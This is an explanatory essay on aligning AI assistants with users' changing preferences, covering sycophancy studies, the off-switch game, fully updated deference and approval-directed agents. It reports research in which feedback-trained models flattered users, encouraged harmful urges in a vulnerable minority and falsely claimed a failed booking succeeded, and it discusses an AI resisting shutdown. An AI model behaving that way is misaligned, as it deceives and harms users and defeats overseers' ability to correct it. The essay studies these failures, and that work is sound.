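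Three experiments with 2,405 people tested what such approval does. In two of them, participants imagined being one of the people whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. All then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The table compares people who got approval with people who got disapproval, on a scale from 1 to 7:

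| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, stated source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had read disapproval, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval. Telling people the advice came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not weaken its effect on their judgement. A more neutral tone did not weaken that effect either.

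People rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and had more trust in the approving AI's competence and integrity. They were also about 13% more likely to say they would use it again. A satisfaction predictor trained on these ratings would learn to favour approval, and the raters would not consider it flattery. Some of them described the approving chatbot as objective or fair.

The comparison has no neutral adviser. In the live chats, the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference may therefore come from the harsh version making people feel worse about themselves than they should, so their preference for the other version isn't surprising. A fair-minded chatbot might have been nearly as popular as the approving one. Cheng and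 colleagues say they left out a neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as approval.

The researchers also chose live conflicts in which reasonable people could side with either party, so the results don't show which group judged its own case better. The imagined conflicts are stronger evidence of distorted judgement, because the approving replies to them contradicted a clear verdict. All three experiments measured intentions straight after one conversation, so they can't show how many people later apologised.

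### Conversations that people like and may regret

In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic looked for related effects in everyday use (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). It used an automated system to check 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude for three risks. The conversation could give the user false beliefs, the user could leave moral judgements to the AI, or the user could let it make decisions that should reflect her own values. In some conversations, people repeatedly asked for romantic messages and seemed to send them word for word.

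Severe cases were rare. The most common, false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. All three risks were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher rate of thumbs-up than the baseline. In a separate test with artificial prompts, a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes scored the riskier reply higher.

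The ratings come only from users who chose to give feedback, and conversations about love or health may get more thumbs-up than failed attempts to fix a spreadsheet, regardless of how the AI behaves. The study also measures only the potential for harm, because researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what the user did next. Sharma and colleagues add that people may have a lasting wish to defer to someone else, which is not necessarily a mistake.

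A few transcripts show how users reacted later. Some users sent a message that the AI had drafted and came back regretting it. One wrote, "it wasn't me". A later rating would record their change of mind. Other users adopted conspiracy theories that the AI had confirmed, and acted on them. A user who still believes such a theory has no reason to lower the rating, however long the developer waits to ask for it.

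### Manipulating only the users who respond to it

An assistant that manipulates everyone is fairly easy to detect. Williams and colleagues tested whether training on user feedback could produce one that manipulates only a few people. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, these users described an urge, such as to take drugs again, to a chatbot acting as a therapist. Most rewarded sound advice, but a minority, whom Williams and colleagues call gameable, rewarded encouragement to act on the urge.

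When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model still learned to encourage those users' harmful urges while giving the others appropriate advice. Such a small share is enough because the model can gain a little reward from the gameable users without losing any from the rest. If each user gives 1 for the kind of reply she rewards and 0 for the other kind, sound advice for everyone earns an average of 0.98, encouragement for everyone earns 0.02, and a policy that distinguishes the two groups earns 1.

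To do this, the model has to recognise gameable users well enough. Suppose 2 in 100 users are gameable, and some sign in the conversation appears with 90% of them and 1% of the rest. Out of 100 users, the model then picks out 1.8 gameable ones and 0.98 others on average, and acting on the sign still raises overall satisfaction. If the sign appears with 2% of the rest, the model picks out 1.96 others, and acting on it no longer raises overall satisfaction. In the experiment, the signs were easy to find because the simulated users' descriptions often made them sound gullible or dependent, although Williams and colleagues report that the result didn't require this. Real users who remember to rate anything may be harder to tell apart, but a chatbot with a long memory of each user has more information to use.

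After training with 2% gameable users, the model scored the same as before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, even though its behaviour had changed. Mixing in ordinary safety training data, even as much as 75% of the total, removed little of the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

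In another setting, similar to the hotel example, an assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying but began to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users who no longer wanted a ticket no longer had a reason to complain about not getting one.

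These experiments all used simulated users, who follow their script more reliably than people do. The results show that the incentive can produce this behaviour in small models, including a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, but the experiments don't measure how common it is in deployed systems.

### Earlier or later preferences

The user who no longer wants to go to New York may be right. Perhaps the weather is terrible and she had forgotten to check. To say that the assistant manipulated her, we need some view of whether her preference before or after the conversation counts.

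In Liang and colleagues' formula for hindsight ratings, the user's preferences, θ, are fixed, so the formula doesn't cover this question. Micah Carroll, who also worked on the booking experiment, and several colleagues addressed it in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). The paper extends the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning so that the user's reward function can change over time, including in response to the system's actions. In that setting, a method that assumes fixed preferences may reward a system for changing them.

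Suppose the traveller's assistant has three options. It can book a quiet hotel far from the venue. It can talk her into loving nightlife and book the room above the nightclub. Or it can introduce her to jazz, because she asked to learn about it, and book a room above a jazz club.

| Option | Value by her earlier preferences | Value by her later preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, quiet hotel | 6 | 6 |
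| Nightclub, after persuasion | 2 | 9 |
| Jazz club, after lessons | 2 | 9 |

If her later preferences count, the assistant should change her, and the nightclub is as good as the jazz club. If her earlier ones count, the assistant should never teach her anything she doesn't already value, which rules out much of education. A third rule accepts an option only if both versions of her prefer it to no help. If no help is worth 3 to both, this rule blocks both clubs. The rows for the two clubs are identical, so no rule based only on these numbers can allow one and forbid the other.

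Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of serving someone whose preferences change, and conclude that each either permits influence people wouldn't want or is too cautious. Hibbard's later proposal to judge outcomes by people's views at a different time involves the same choice, because someone still has to pick the time.

The two clubs differ in how the change came about. The traveller asked for the jazz lessons and knew what they were for, while the assistant praised nightlife because it couldn't find a quiet room. In *Position*, a paper arguing for AI that serves long-term well-being, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) suggest building on this kind of consent. Users could opt in to a mode in which the AI acts as a coach and challenges them, as long as it gives its reasons and lets them overrule it. The user's earlier self would approve the process of change without having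 to approve the result.

Consent given in advance has limits, since the people most easily influenced may also be the quickest to agree. Anderson and colleagues would also measure success by delayed outcomes such as reduced regret and progress towards the user's goals. Measuring regret is useful when someone comes to see a mistake, but the traveller above the nightclub has no regrets. Her original goals are a better check. If she wanted quiet so she could give a good talk at the conference, the assistant could ask how the talk went.

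### When agreement is right

Training a system to stop giving in to users is less safe than it may seem, because users are often right, and someone who objects to an answer may have noticed a real mistake. Suppose an assistant's answers are right 90% of the time, and users object to 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. After an objection, the probability that the answer is right falls to 75%. The assistant should keep the answer but check it, and change its mind if the user also supplies good evidence.

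In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested whether training can separate these cases. They asked four small open models factual questions. If the model answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure, and a good model should keep its answer. If the model answered incorrectly, the user supplied a reference note that supported the correct answer, and a good model should change its answer.

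Before any special training, Llama-3.1-8B gave up 70.5% of its correct answers under pressure on average, while Qwen3-8B gave up 17.1%. The four models corrected between 54% and 64% of their wrong answers when given the note, but between 40% and 56% when the user presented the same note as her own opinion. So even models that yield easily to pressure gave less weight to evidence that seemed to come from the user.

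Ma and colleagues then trained the models to resist pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave up its correct answers less often, by 32.9 percentage points, but it also corrected its mistakes less often, by 53.7 points when given the reference note. But on questions about little-known people and things, the same training improved both its resistance, by 41.9 points, and its use of evidence, by 9.6 points. Qwen3-8B, which rarely gave in before the training, gave in more often afterward on all four sets of questions.

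Training on both goals at once worked better, but Ma and colleagues found that it still failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. They also found that many of the same internal components were active in both kinds of answer change, which may explain why training on one affects the other. Adjusting the model's internal activity to separate the two brought only modest gains, and not for every model.

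In the hotel example, a traveller might paste in a notice that the conference has moved to another building. An assistant trained to resist her would keep a booking that is now an hour from the venue. Such resistance also hurts the assistant's tone. Anderson and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's users complained when it was too affirming and again when it became cold.

The models in Ma and colleagues' study have at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may distinguish pressure from evidence more easily. The study's questions have known answers, so the researchers could count how often a model gave in without good reason. That isn't possible for the quarrels that people described to the chatbots in Cheng and colleagues' study, because nobody has a set of correct answers for them. A developer who trains a model to side with its users less often therefore can't easily tell how much of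 the agreement they removed was justified.

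## Uncertainty about the user, questions and commands to stop

When a traveller tells her assistant to stop, the assistant can treat her words as evidence or as an instruction. If it treats them as evidence, it lowers its estimate of the chance that she will like the booking, and carries on if that chance is still high enough. If it treats them as an instruction, it stops regardless of its prediction. Uncertainty about what she wants gives an assistant that treats her words as evidence a reason to listen to her, but that reason weakens as the assistant becomes more confident.

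### A game with one reward

In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine watches a person, assumes that she acts efficiently, and infers what reward she is pursuing. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) identify two flaws in using this method to align a machine with a person. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning may learn to get coffee for itself, when it should get coffee for that person. Second, efficient behaviour teaches the robot poorly, because someone who makes coffee as fast as possible never shows it where the spare supplies are.

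Their alternative is an assistance game, played by a human and a robot. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, both players' actions and a parameter θ that describes the human's preferences. The human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and updates these probabilities as it watches her. Sharing the reward gives the human a reason to teach the robot her preferences and the robot a reason to learn them, though nobody programmed teaching or learning as a goal.

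In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. Two paperclips are worth 1.04 to her and one of each is worth 1, so she would make two paperclips if she considered only her own items. The robot would then infer that she clearly prefers paperclips and make 90 more, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, the robot can infer that she is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50. Her own items are then worth 0.04 less, but the robot's are worth 3.2 more.

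*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a similar advantage in a cooking task, where the human chose her actions to be informative and the robot interpreted them that way. But these solutions assume that each player knows how the other will behave. A traveller who scrolls past a cheap hotel may be showing her assistant that she wants something better, or she may not have noticed it.

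According to the survey *AI Alignment* (2023), such games are meant to remove a machine's incentive to exploit flaws in human oversight, rather than to strengthen that oversight. The clearest test of that aim is whether the machine lets someone switch it off.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a robot three options: take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain whether the action would achieve that.

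Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately yields 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the robot waits and she allows the action only when it is good for her, the average is 6, because she blocks the bad outcomes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. The reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem, since the robot gives up nothing to get the evidence her decision provides.

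People make mistakes, though. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, she blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones:

6(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 6 − 10*e*

Waiting beats acting only when *e* is below 0.4. For any probability *p* that the action is good, waiting yields 10*p* − 10*e* and acting yields 20*p* − 10, so waiting is better when *e* is below 1 − *p*. This means the human's chance of erring must be lower than the robot's estimate of its own.

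| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting | Waiting for a human who never errs | Error rate at which acting becomes as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 6 | 8 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.98 | 9.6 | 9.8 | 0.02 |

A system that is 98% confident in its action no longer benefits from waiting for a human who errs one time in twenty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this result in some cases, such as when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool alone and it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

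They also model a person who errs mainly when little is at stake. If the action is worth *U* to her, she allows it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. When β is 5, she makes the wrong choice 12% of the time if *U* is 10 or −10, and 45% of the time if it is 1 or −1. Waiting for her decision is safer than her overall error rate suggests, because most of her mistakes have small consequences.

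A designer could try to keep the robot deferential by making it less confident than the evidence warrants. In the paper's simulations, this strengthened the incentive to wait but made the robot less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. The robot did best when its uncertainty matched the evidence, which is another argument for calibration.

### Why a stop should not be one vote among several

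Deferring to someone's decision is different from treating her answer only as evidence. Suppose an assistant is 98% confident that a booking is good, and the traveller's answers are wrong 5% of the time. If she says no, the probability that the booking is good falls only to about 72%. An assistant that treats her answer only as evidence therefore books the room whether she says yes or no. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, makes the general point that an agent can value information as Good's theorem requires and still not defer, because deferring means following the answer even when the agent believes the answer is wrong.

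Neth gives further reasons not to count on deference. Some agents shouldn't always want free information, including those that give extra weight to the worst case and those that aren't certain to update their beliefs correctly. No one can be sure of building a machine that always updates correctly, since exact updating takes an impractical amount of computation in general.

If the 98% is accurate, overruling the traveller is the better policy, worth 9.6 against 9.3 for obeying her. If the predictor is overconfident and the true figure is 60%, overruling her is worth only 2, while obeying her is worth 5.5. Obeying is 0.3 worse in the first case and 3.5 better in the second, so it is the better policy overall if the chance of this much overconfidence is above about 8%. That threshold is low for a system that searches many options, because the search tends to pick the ones its predictor overrates.

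An assistant that took this doubt into account would lower its estimate to about 95%, and would then have no reason to overrule her. But an overconfident assistant hasn't done this, so the designer has to ensure that a command to stop ends the action regardless of how satisfied the assistant expects the user to be. Mistaken stops also often do less harm than the calculation assumes. If the traveller halts a good booking, she can usually tell the assistant to start again, but she may not be able to undo a non-refundable payment.

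The toddler example shows that such a rule needs limits. Designers can decide in advance who may give the command, as they would for a car, instead of letting the machine judge each time whether the person is being rational. They also have to define what stopping involves. An assistant that has cancelled one room and not yet booked another should do nothing further except tell the traveller that she has no room booked.

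### When the machine has finished learning

The table suggests that if a machine keeps learning what people want, it will grow more confident and lose its reason to wait for them. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article from an online encyclopedia with many entries on AI alignment, raises this as an objection to relying on a machine's uncertainty to control it.

In the article's example, an AI considers three goals possible and begins to pursue the first. When it sees its programmers approach the off switch, it infers that the first goal was wrong and that the other two are equally likely. To use invented numbers, the AI would achieve 10 by pursuing the right goal and 0 by pursuing the wrong one, so guessing would achieve 5 on average. People working without the AI would pursue the right goal less efficiently and achieve 6, so shutting down looks better than guessing. But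 the AI could also prevent the shutdown, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then achieve nearly 10. If it foresees this, it has a reason to resist the shutdown while it is still uncertain.

If the 10 measured what people really want, they might be glad that the AI resisted. But the AI measures success by whatever its learning rule arrives at, and that rule may be wrong in a way that more evidence can't correct. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It needs people only to learn that colour, so once they answer "red", it has no further use for them.

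Designers can't keep an AI deferring to people by making the right goal impossible to learn. According to Arbital, the AI defers only if it believes that what people do is closely related to the right goal, and then it can learn the goal by watching them.

The blog also published an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a co-author of both papers on assistance games. Russell replied that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had ruled out the alternatives at the start. An AI that considered a broader range of possible goals would act cautiously, ask permission and keep learning. He argued that even continuing to observe people is an action, so the AI has a reason to ask permission unless observing is guaranteed to be harmless. If its goal ended up only slightly wrong, he added, people might still get 99.9% of what they could have had, probably far more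 than they would achieve by themselves.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He thinks any learning rule people now know how to write would settle on something far from human values. A perfect rule would produce an AI that served people well but still wouldn't let them correct it. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct.

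That seems quite possible for the satisfaction predictors now in use. A classifier trained on hearts can represent uncertainty about whether a reply will get a heart, but not about whether hearts are the right thing to aim for, and collecting more hearts won't change that. Russell's reply relies on a much broader uncertainty. Yudkowsky adds that developers don't know how to give a modern AI system a chosen goal, let alone a chosen uncertainty about its goal. Russell accepts this for systems based purely on deep learning, but expects that future systems may also use other methods. The objection matters most for an AI that can prevent a shutdown, which a booking assistant can't do.

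Another approach is to build the off switch into the machine's goals. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes a machine that pursues one goal until someone presses the switch, and then a different one, presumably shutting itself down. An earlier attempt by Nate Soares and colleagues shows why this is hard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise its best result as a machine that was indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Such a machine has no reason to resist being switched off or to keep the switch working.

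### Approval of the action

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has instead proposed an approval-directed agent, which takes the action its user would rate most highly if she thought about it at length. In a discussion on Arbital, he considers a user who tells an AI to paint all the cars pink. The AI treats the order as evidence about which individual steps she would approve of. She would rate a step more highly for getting cars painted, but she would reject one with huge side effects, such as painting over the windscreens.

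Immediate satisfaction can give quite different results from approval on reflection. The traveller would be pleased to read that her room is quiet, whether or not it is. If she knew everything the assistant knows and could reflect on the message, she would not approve of sending her a false one. She also would not approve of a campaign to make her love nightlife because the assistant can't find a quiet room, but she could still approve of the jazz lessons she asked for. Approval on reflection therefore separates the campaign from the lessons, which looked identical when only the outcomes counted.

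This target also gives an agent a better reason to obey a command to stop. An agent that has learned everything about the traveller's taste in hotels may have nothing to gain from her veto, but she would still disapprove if it ignored her. So it stops, provided it has correctly learned what she would disapprove of.

That condition is hard to meet because nobody can observe the verdict she would reach after long reflection. Developers have to predict it from ordinary ratings, and the raters in Wen and colleagues' study accepted many wrong answers even though they had the evidence. Training hard on predicted approval would also favor answers that the predictor wrongly scores highly, just as with predicted satisfaction. It is also unclear how long the imagined reflection should last, or who chooses the facts she reflects on. If the assistant chooses them, it can influence the verdict.

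An approval-directed agent may also miss good actions that its user doesn't understand well enough to approve. The user could avoid this by approving of a method, just as patients accept a tested treatment without knowing how it works, but then she depends on someone else's tests.

Christiano wants to turn as many of these difficulties as possible into learning problems. For example, an agent could learn to avoid plans with large side effects because the user rejects them. He considers it an empirical question which difficulties can be solved this way. Yudkowsky worries that the answer may come too late. A simple system may seem to have learned the concept only because its tests resemble its training, and the first real test may come when a failure is already catastrophic. He doesn't object to trying both approaches in parallel.

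### When a question is worth asking

An assistant that is unsure whether to act or stop can ask the user. Neth takes an example from a 2019 book by Russell, in which an assistant considers booking an expensive hotel. The hotel's value to the user could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely, so booking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, the user agrees with probability 0.6, and a hotel she agrees to is worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 18, and the assistant should ask if the interruption reduces that value by less than 8.

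If the value instead ranges from −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking 40.5, so even a small interruption outweighs the benefit of asking. Mistakes also matter more here. If her answer misstates her preference more than about 1.2% of the time and the assistant has to follow it, booking without asking is better even if the interruption doesn't bother her. The assistant could avoid that loss by reserving the right to overrule a mistaken answer, but it would then be asking only for her opinion, not her permission. The assistant should obey a standing order to stop in either case.

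The form of the question also affects its value. Suppose the traveller means one of two hotels with similar names, and the first is right with probability 0.6. With the payoffs from the off-switch game, booking the first without asking has an average payoff of 2. If the assistant asks "Shall I book this one?" and gives up when she says no, the average payoff is 6. If it asks which of the two she means, it can always book the right one, for a payoff of 10. Compared with booking without asking, the first question adds 4 and the second adds 8, though both take her a few seconds to answer.

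If she can cancel for free, a wrong booking might be worth −1 to her instead of −10. Booking the first hotel straight away is then worth 6 − 0.4 = 5.6, and asking permission adds only 0.4, so it may be better to book the room, tell her exactly what was booked and let her object.

A question helps only if some answer would change what the assistant does, and if the person knows the answer. The traveller can say whether she wants quiet but not whether the hotel is quiet, so for that the assistant should phone the hotel. (The earlier hotel calculation covers checks of this kind.)

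Sometimes each side has half of the answer. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe a user who wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, while the assistant knows whether the code it has is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

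| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for the user's decision without telling her which code it has, her best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The assistant does better, averaging 1.75, if it runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. So even when the user is perfectly rational and shares the assistant's goal, the best policy can be to act without waiting for her. If the assistant tells her which code it has, she can decide correctly every time, and the average rises to 2.

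A good request for permission therefore includes the facts that the person needs. Garber and colleagues prove that if either side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision. They also construct cases where, under the best joint policy, the assistant defers less often because the user has more information or because the two can exchange a limited message. Better communication therefore may not make the assistant defer more, although it never lowers the total payoff.

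Training on users' reactions led Cursor's coding agent to ask too many questions and led Meta's chatbots, which were trained on heart reactions, to ask fewer. Neither result shows how many questions users need.

To find out whether an agent should ask or guess, developers could give it the same vague request twice, have it guess in one run and ask in the other, and let the user judge both results. Suppose the guess scores 70, one question raises the score to 75, and two more raise it to 77. If the effort of answering each question counts as 2 points, the agent should ask the first and skip the others. Rewarding it for the final score minus the user's effort would discourage both evasive questions and careless guesses, as long as the user's judgement of the result is sound.

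### Whether preferences are the right target

Asking works best when people already have an answer. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that they often don't, because people form many of their preferences during the interaction. They cite research showing that people rank options differently depending on whether they choose between them, rate them or price them. People are also more likely to prefer a medical treatment when they read how many patients survive it than when they read how many die, even though the probabilities are identical. An assistant that asks "Would you like somewhere lively or somewhere dull?" helps create the preference it records.

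Preferences also exist at several levels. Kanwal and Tran distinguish momentary wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of a person's identity, and general values. A traveller may want another drink, a good night's sleep and a reputation for giving clear talks. A single satisfaction score doesn't show which of these it reflects.

They therefore treat a person's preferences and beliefs as things that change over time, partly through what the system does and how it presents its options. The system should try to improve her well-being, but only by routes that meet certain constraints. One is coherence. At each time *t*, the designers measure how strongly the levels of preference disagree, *Dₜ*, and they accept a course of events only if

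Σₜ γᵗ · *Dₜ* ≤ ε

where γ determines how much later conflict counts and ε is the most conflict they will tolerate. A second constraint is that the person, judging by her preferences at the end of the period, mustn't strongly regret how things went. Others concern manipulation, accurate beliefs and her ability to act for herself.

The traveller who has learned to love the nightclub passes the test of regret, and perhaps the test of coherence if she no longer cares about sleep. Her case therefore depends mostly on the limit on manipulation, and designers would need to say which kinds of influence it forbids. Kanwal and Tran present their mathematics as a starting point. Nobody can observe the levels of preference directly, and choosing ε means judging how much inner conflict is acceptable.

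Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more broadly in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences don't capture all of human values. They also argue that people may hold values they can't compare on a single scale, so a rational person need not act as if she were maximising one number. They propose aligning an AI system with standards that suit its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected agree on.

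A good travel agent doesn't lie about a room, even if the lie would please the client, and she stops when the client tells her to. Neither duty depends on whether she predicts the client will be satisfied, so neither weakens as she grows more confident in her prediction.

Defenders of preferences can answer that an agent's main duty is still to book what the client wants, so the agent still has to find out what that is. They can also count a wish not to be deceived or manipulated as another preference, though a score based on ratings may never reflect it. Someone also has to write the standards, and people disagree about how far an assistant should protect users from their own choices. A standard that most people accept could still be bad for a particular traveller.

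How much the dispute matters depends on the task. Treating preferences as given is usually reasonable when an assistant is booking a hotel for a conference, because the date doesn't change when the assistant asks about it and most people know roughly what they can afford. It is much less reasonable for an AI companion that someone talks to every evening for a year.
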